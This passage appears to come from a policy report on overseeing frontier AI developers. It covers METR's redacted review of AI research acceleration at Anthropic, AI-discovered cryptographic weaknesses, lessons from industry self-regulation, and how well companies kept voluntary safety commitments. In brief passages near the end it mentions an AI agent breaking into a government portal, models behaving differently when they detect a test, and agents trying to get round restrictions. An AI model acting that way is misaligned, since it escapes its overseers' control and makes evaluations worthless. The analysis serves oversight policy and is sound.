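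METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. If METR is right, a government that watched only chips and data centres would miss the main cause.

The evidence behind these judgments is mostly secret, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The company said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't tell whether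 another expert would have interpreted it differently.

The study did let METR check one of Anthropic's public statements against a private version. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

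So the public wording understated the acceleration without being plainly false, a problem that only someone with the private version could find. The understatement mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold.

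METR's work is strong evidence against the claim that only industry knows enough. A team smaller than many university research groups learned enough in eleven weeks to correct a leading developer's account of itself, and Anthropic broadly agrees with the findings. But METR's staff are unusually skilled and needed employees to explain the data, so other auditors may not be able to do the same. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

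Members of parliament have found it harder to get the evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused a week later. Writing on its behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that a fear of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence.

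Byrne's argument is stronger, unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company, which would at least test whether a legislature can get what a nonprofit has already seen.

### The weaknesses in encryption

METR knew which question it wanted to answer. Governments also depend on companies to tell them about discoveries that nobody outside was looking for.

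In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find two improved attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic described both publicly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

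By December the companies were being more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, and The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

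The NSA has its own codebreakers, so it may have known about some of these weaknesses already. But without inside access, it would have struggled to find out that two private companies knew about them too. The agency might not have learned this from a review before release, because a benchmark measures whether a model is good at finding flaws, while an actual discovery depends on which cipher researchers choose and how much computing power they use.

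Officials also need expertise to assess a cryptographic attack once a company has reported it. Some attacks are easy to check, because a person with the code can run it and see whether it recovers a secret key. Others are only somewhat faster than the best known method, and a specialist has to check the reasoning. Even a computer-checked proof is useful only if somebody has stated the right theorem.

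In this case the companies came forward, apparently without being legally required to. A company with less goodwill, or one that feared an order to stop its research, might have kept quiet. California's duty to report critical safety incidents wouldn't obviously help, since a successful research project isn't an incident. A separate duty to report dangerous discoveries would cover such a project, though legislators would have to define "dangerous" precisely enough that companies didn't report every bug.

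### Whether an industry body would see more

A body such as SAFA could make access a condition of membership, and its staff would probably understand what they saw. Companies share some things more readily with each other than with the public. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to exchange information about flaws and threats, and the joint cryptography statement required two rivals to coordinate on something very sensitive.

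But the information METR found most useful is what rivals would most like to have. Anthropic removed it specifically to keep it from other developers, and those developers would help run an industry body. A company is unlikely to give an organisation partly governed by OpenAI and Google more than it gave METR.

Past cooperation between rivals has been fairly shallow. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but only models that were already public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, says that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard for social and legal reasons, and that companies that tried private programmes for sharing evidence found them very difficult.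 Researchers at AI companies mostly learn about their competitors' safety work from published papers and reports, which usually lack the details needed to copy a method.

SAFA could get around this by hiring independent staff and forbidding them to share one member's secrets with the others. That might work, but SAFA would then have access to the companies because its staff were independent of them, and METR already has access on that basis. SAFA's remaining advantages over METR would be a steadier budget and a membership contract that is harder to leave than a pilot study. The contract would have to be strict, because a developer that could quietly withdraw before a bad report would be no easier to monitor than it is now.

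### Arguments over compulsory access

Voluntary access is most likely to fail when it matters most, because a developer with something to hide can decline. It also discourages openness. Anthropic gave METR access and then faced weeks of questions about acceleration and redactions. METR has published no comparable study of research speed at OpenAI or Google. If every frontier developer had to admit evaluators, none would suffer for going first, and evaluators would have less reason to soften their reports to keep their access.

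Cotra adds a scientific reason for making more evidence public. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders should begin by producing evidence. If evaluators publish that evidence with their methods, other scientists can check their reasoning and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly to a company. Compulsory access would help with this only if the law also limited redactions, because outside scientists can't check evidence that a regulator keeps private.

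The most serious objection is that sharing this material more widely would make it easier to steal. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A law that sent the same material to a dozen agencies would give attackers many more such opportunities.

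Leaks to competitors could also make AI progress even harder for governments to follow, if Anthropic is right that the redacted material would speed up other developers. Secrets can leak without a break-in, because people move between evaluators, government offices and AI companies and take what they know with them.

Compulsion might also make companies less helpful. METR thanked employees at all four developers for putting substantial effort into the pilot, which had no established procedure. A company facing a legal demand may instead have its lawyers provide only what the law requires. And governments could abuse the power, for instance by using a safety review to pressure a company they disliked.

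These objections seem to justify limiting compulsory access more than rejecting it. Evaluators can work on the company's own machines, as METR's team now does at Anthropic. A law could restrict access to a small vetted team, temporarily bar its members from working for a competitor, and let a court settle disputes. It could also have an independent official, rather than the company, redact the public version to remove anything that would help criminals or competitors, while the regulator kept the full version.

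Even a well-written law would mostly bind companies within Britain's jurisdiction. Commons committees can formally call for documents, but they have no effective penalty for a company that refuses, and most of the evidence Byrne wants is presumably in California. If Britain made access a condition of selling models in the UK, it would have to be willing to lose a model that many British businesses use.

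## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Even a monitor with full access can fail if companies face no consequences for the problems it finds. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have each policed themselves for decades, with very different results. In a few cases, researchers have measured those results carefully enough to suggest why they differ.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

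In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and other tasks.

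The codes listed what a company had to do, but not how much it had to achieve. Each member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but set its own target. Each year it graded its own progress in a report signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

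In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required these plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of the most toxic chemical counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. Otherwise, a company with large factories would look worse than one with small factories even if it ran them better.

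Companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies that stayed out. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. Another test looked for changes in companies that joined or left during the period and found no significant effect. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made its members worse, but they found no evidence that it improved them.

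The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the pace picked up after 1990. The faster pace came from non-members, while members of Responsible Care went on improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention towards the companies that hadn't joined. Anyone who looked only at the industry's total would probably have called the programme a success.

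The study's models explain little of the change in emissions from year to year, because emissions often fall in jumps when a plant installs new equipment. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier at the start. The study didn't measure accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems that a scheme like Responsible Care has to overcome. Adverse selection means poor performers join to borrow the others' good name. Moral hazard means members make less effort after joining because nobody checks. Free riding means companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it. Responsible Care was especially exposed to these problems because its members wanted to protect their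 reputation, and an association can do that by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

The association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s, so these results apply to the earlier version. California's SB 53 resembles that version in letting AI developers write their own safety plans, but the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its plan.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

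After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations wasn't enough to keep a nuclear plant safe. It urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO.

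INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. In 1991 the inspections took place about every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Inspectors hold plants to a higher standard than the legal minimum and report to the utility's chief executive. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it holds members to account partly through numerical grades, pressure from other companies and insurance rates. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. A presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes cases that led to changes of leadership and a shutdown.

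INPO has no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

Utilities also had a strong reason to care about each other's safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), an account of how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island, refers to this shared risk. Federal law also requires the operator of every large American reactor to help pay if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, by up to about $158 million per reactor.

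INPO's results look good. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). MIT researchers estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so these improvements made plants more profitable as well as safer.

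It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because all the utilities joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found corrosion that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught. It had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

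Utilities can be frank with INPO because it doesn't publish its reports, but this secrecy can also keep safety problems from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public warning because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. One concerned a type of relief valve that could leak and disable a safety system, a problem that people living near the plants might not have known about.

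The industry's success could also weaken the regulator that INPO depends on. In 1982 the NRC cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended a new plan to reduce inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC cut inspections too much, INPO would lose much of its power over a utility that refused to cooperate.

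INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors has joined its scheme for reactor suppliers, though several others say they may join. Many start-ups have only designs on paper, and they haven't yet seen how INPO could save them money. But an accident at one of their reactors could damage the whole industry.

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, the national commission investigating the disaster recommended that the oil industry create a body like INPO, arguing that the industry's reputation depended on its worst performers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The commission also thought the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying compromised its role in setting safety standards, Petroleum News reported. The oil companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011,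 but put it inside the institute.

### FINRA's record

FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American brokerages, has more legal power than INPO and uses it often. From 2004 to 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms a year, banned 433 people from the industry and collected $97.4 million in fines, but they missed two enormous frauds.

Bernard Madoff took clients' savings, claimed to invest them and paid earlier clients with later clients' money. When he confessed in December 2008, the estimated losses were $64 billion, including profits that had never existed. FINRA or its predecessor had examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*.

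After Madoff's fraud came to light, FINRA's board asked a committee of its public members to find out what had gone wrong. Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*, say FINRA mostly believed what firms told it. Madoff's firm said it had no customer accounts. It ran the fraudulent business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts. FINRA also had no authority over investment advice. Examiners noticed large, regular payments to a related firm that brought in investors, but they didn't look into the payments. The committee urged FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms" and check some of that data with banks and auditors.

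The failure over Allen Stanford's fraud is harder to excuse, because between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources told FINRA's predecessor that the certificates of deposit Stanford sold from an offshore bank might be fraudulent. One was the SEC, which sent a five-page letter explaining why the returns were "too good to be true". The predecessor's staff in Dallas cut their investigation short, partly because they weren't sure that the certificates counted as securities, and fined Stanford's firm $10,000 for its advertising. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and $7.2 billion by the time the SEC closed the scheme in February 2009.

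A purely public regulator might have done no better. The SEC had also examined Madoff's business, and a review for the agency found that its examiners hadn't obtained independent data to check his trades. If they had, they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious (SEC 2009). Both the SEC and FINRA relied too much on records supplied by the firm they were inspecting.

Ordinary misconduct is a better guide to FINRA's everyday performance. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, such as a regulatory offence or a dispute resolved in a customer's favour. About a third of these advisers were repeat offenders. The study used FINRA's public database and covered about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015.

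Brokerages punish misconduct, but other brokerages partly undo the punishment by hiring the offenders. About half of advisers lose their jobs after an offence, and 44% of those find work in the industry within a year, so roughly 70 of every 100 offenders are still advising people a year later. Egan and colleagues found that the firms willing to hire them tend to employ other past offenders and are less likely to fire people for new misconduct. At some firms more than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

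Misconduct is more common at firms that serve ordinary savers, who may not know that they can look up an adviser's record. FINRA's database therefore mainly helps the customers who need it least. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns among advisers registered with the SEC, though most of those are also registered with FINRA. Their results show that misconduct persists under self-regulation, but not whether a government agency would reduce it.

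### Credit ratings and Boeing's delegated certification

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its business to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

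Bad forecasts explain part of this, since the agencies badly underestimated how far American house prices could fall. But two studies suggest that the payment system also mattered. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, summarise both of them:

- Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored securities after their sale made more accurate judgments than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.
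- Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Boeing's arrangement went further, because Boeing's own employees did some of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers certify parts of their aircraft on its behalf because it doesn't have enough engineers to inspect everything itself, and a manufacturer's engineers know the design best. Supporters of industry-led AI monitoring make much the same argument.

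Boeing added software to its 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. The sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

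Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work to companies, but required the agency to approve the individual employees who do it and forbade companies from interfering with them. The crashes show that delegation is dangerous when the checkers' careers depend on the company they check and the regulator knows too little to notice a mistake. They don't prove that delegation usually fails, because the FAA had delegated some certification for decades while flying became much safer.

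### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. The state's High Court tried to prevent conflicts of interest when it set up the system. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

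These safeguards didn't work. Factories in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They left about half of them in the ordinary system and made four changes for the rest:

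1. Each factory got an auditor chosen at random, whom it couldn't replace.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory or the auditor.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they presumably looked plausible. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

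Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was complying. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system. If pollution readings followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, including closing them and cutting off their electricity.

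Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor chosen at random will still do poor work if the fee doesn't cover the work, and one who is paid well can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. The experiment also ran for only two years, in one Indian state. It would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator hadn't been willing to punish factories that exceeded the limit.

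### What the better schemes had in common

| Scheme | Who chose the checker | What a bad result could cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | Nobody; companies graded themselves | Embarrassment | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| INPO | INPO | Higher insurance costs, pressure on managers, a report to the regulator | Apparently safer plants, but no comparison group |
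| FINRA | FINRA | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Regular discipline, but many repeat offenders and two huge missed frauds |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The seller of the security | Fewer buyers for the security | Inflated ratings |
| Boeing | Boeing, with FAA oversight | A delay or redesign | Two crashes after the FAA missed a dangerous flaw |
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | The regulator's penalties | Far fewer false reports, and less pollution |

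Penalties help, even when they come from outside the industry body. INPO's members had to worry about their insurers and the NRC, while Responsible Care's members had little to fear from anyone. Both industries had a reputation to protect after a terrible accident, so a shared interest in safety evidently isn't enough. FINRA's failures show that even a monitor with strong penalties has to check the facts for itself.

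Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because companies don't mean the promises they make under threat. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

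This evidence doesn't show how self-regulation performs on average. Credit ratings and the 737 MAX are famous for their failures, and people cite INPO because it seems to have worked. There are probably many schemes that nobody has studied and that have done modest good or none. Nash adds that trade associations have adopted environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe, so even a complete list of these codes would cover only unusual industries. The studies of Responsible Care and Gujarat are more reliable because they compare companies within one industry, but each covers only one scheme.

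### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

Frontier developers share some of the losses from each other's accidents. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, the government responded by proposing duties for every developer of the most sophisticated models. There are also few frontier developers, as there were few nuclear utilities. The commission on Deepwater Horizon counted 26 nuclear utilities operating on 66 sites, according to World Nuclear News. A small group can more easily agree on standards and notice when a member ignores them.

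But frontier AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so one could help another run its reactor without losing customers. OpenAI could lose business by helping Anthropic, and might gain some if Anthropic had an embarrassing failure. No law makes AI developers share the cost of each other's accidents. Chinese companies and developers of open models may not join an American industry body, just as most nuclear start-ups have so far not joined INPO, and an accident at a non-member could still hurt the members.

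Only some places have a credible regulator. The EU's AI Office has powers that give companies selling in the EU a reason to take an industry standard seriously. The US government has used export controls against particular models, but it has no equivalent of the NRC's inspectors, who work at nuclear plants all year. Short and Toffel's results suggest that such routine surveillance matters more than an occasional threat. SAFA's planners haven't said what would happen to a member that failed a test, so for now SAFA looks closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO.

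The easiest condition for AI developers to meet is to stop choosing their own auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord are hiring their own, and California's new law lets developers pick and pay their verifiers. A government or an industry body could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign auditors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But there are only a few qualified evaluators to draw from, and some would have to withdraw because of their ties to a developer.

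Repeating a random sample of tests would also help. In Gujarat, factories knew when the auditors were coming and could clean up for the day, but the engineering colleges repeated tests unannounced. A second evaluator could do the same with the version of a model that customers use. This would expose an auditor that had skipped tests or misreported scores, or a developer that had submitted a better-behaved version for its audit.

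Checking that evaluators are honest doesn't show that their test is a good one. A pollution reading measures what harms people, and scientists agree on how to take it. An AI evaluation usually measures performance in a simulation, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in one. Two honest evaluators could therefore get the same reassuring score and both underestimate the danger.

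Nuclear operators had another advantage, because they could count unplanned shutdowns, which happened often enough to reveal a badly run plant before it had a serious accident. AI developers could count attempts by their agents to get round restrictions, but they don't yet all record them the same way. Until they agree on how to look for these attempts, the most careful developer might have the worst figures, because its better monitoring would find more of them.

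INPO also had time to establish itself. Some of its own members challenged it during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority, according to the CSIS presentation. The nuclear industry could wait that long because its reactors changed little in those years.

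## Whether AI companies have kept their own commitments

AI developers have made public safety promises to governments since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to check some of them. The early promises were voluntary, and nobody could fine a company for breaking one. How well companies kept them gives a fair idea of what developers do when only their reputation is at stake.

### The 2023 White House commitments

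Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

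Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

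The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body. None of the other ten companies scored above 53%. Apple scored 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Scores varied even more from one promise to another.

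| Promise | Companies with adequate public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses the model isn't suitable for | 15 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Red-team the model for every type of risk listed | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
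| Detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A thief with the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

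A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company might have excellent defences against theft of its model weights and a good reason not to describe them. But for each of the three questions about weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have revealed more without helping a thief.

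The scoring was generous in other ways. A company got credit for a relevant step even if it also did something that worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. Some promises were also too vague to break, since nobody can say, for example, how much a company has to do to "advance privacy".

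The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. All 16 report what their models can do, but they would want to advertise that anyway. The six leaders may have done well because they already had safety teams, and enough staff to write about what those teams did. The studies of Responsible Care could follow plants before and after their owners joined, but there is no equivalent for AI.

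OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments" and counts this among the building blocks of American AI policy. The developers did sign the commitments, but even OpenAI had public evidence of meeting only 25 of the 30 items.

### The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. This promise was easier to check than most of the White House commitments because it required a document by a set date.

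Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the ten days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then. It said it would finish the framework within three months but took six. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic and 11 other companies had frameworks by March 2026. So eight of the 20 signatories apparently still had none a year after the deadline. Samsung and the French developer Mistral were among those missing from METR's list.

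The signatories also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, and some have published the results late. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, though Google had described the release as experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a safety report about six weeks later.

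In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The index covers much more than the Seoul commitments, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules, so a low grade doesn't show that a company broke its commitments. However, the ranking is similar to the one for the White House commitments, with the same three developers ahead of Meta.

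In the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. Anthropic had already made much the same promise on its own, but withdrew it in 2026.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under it, if a model became good enough at a dangerous task, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. If it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

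Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

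Anthropic also doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It quoted a report from RAND, an American research organisation, that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Governments had been slow to act and were more interested in competitiveness. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

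According to Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, Anthropic also argued that its old policy could have made it less candid about its own models, because a company that has to pause once it declares a threshold crossed has a strong reason not to declare it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons regardless, but protecting model weights against hostile states is now only a recommendation for the industry. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals. It will grade its own progress towards these goals.

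The original promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that almost every commitment therefore depended on what competitors did.

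However, Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It used to start with strong safeguards, which it could relax if rivals had none. If two developers follow the new rule and neither has a clear lead, each can wait indefinitely for the other to strengthen its safeguards. Under the old rule, both would have started with the stronger ones.

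Anthropic also removed a threshold that required it to make a detailed case that risks were acceptable once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 of the policy kept only the higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. The change soon mattered, because by autumn METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

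Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to support it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

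Anthropic's honesty is a reasonable defence of the company, but it doesn't strengthen the case for relying on voluntary promises. Anthropic withdrew this promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been most expensive. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which has no exception for what competitors do.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its commitments, and that some decided AI companies' safety promises were now worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. But anyone relying on the policy has to keep rereading it, since Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic does publish a marked-up comparison with the revisions, which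 makes the changes easy to find.

### The statement against Anthropic, and a six-week delay

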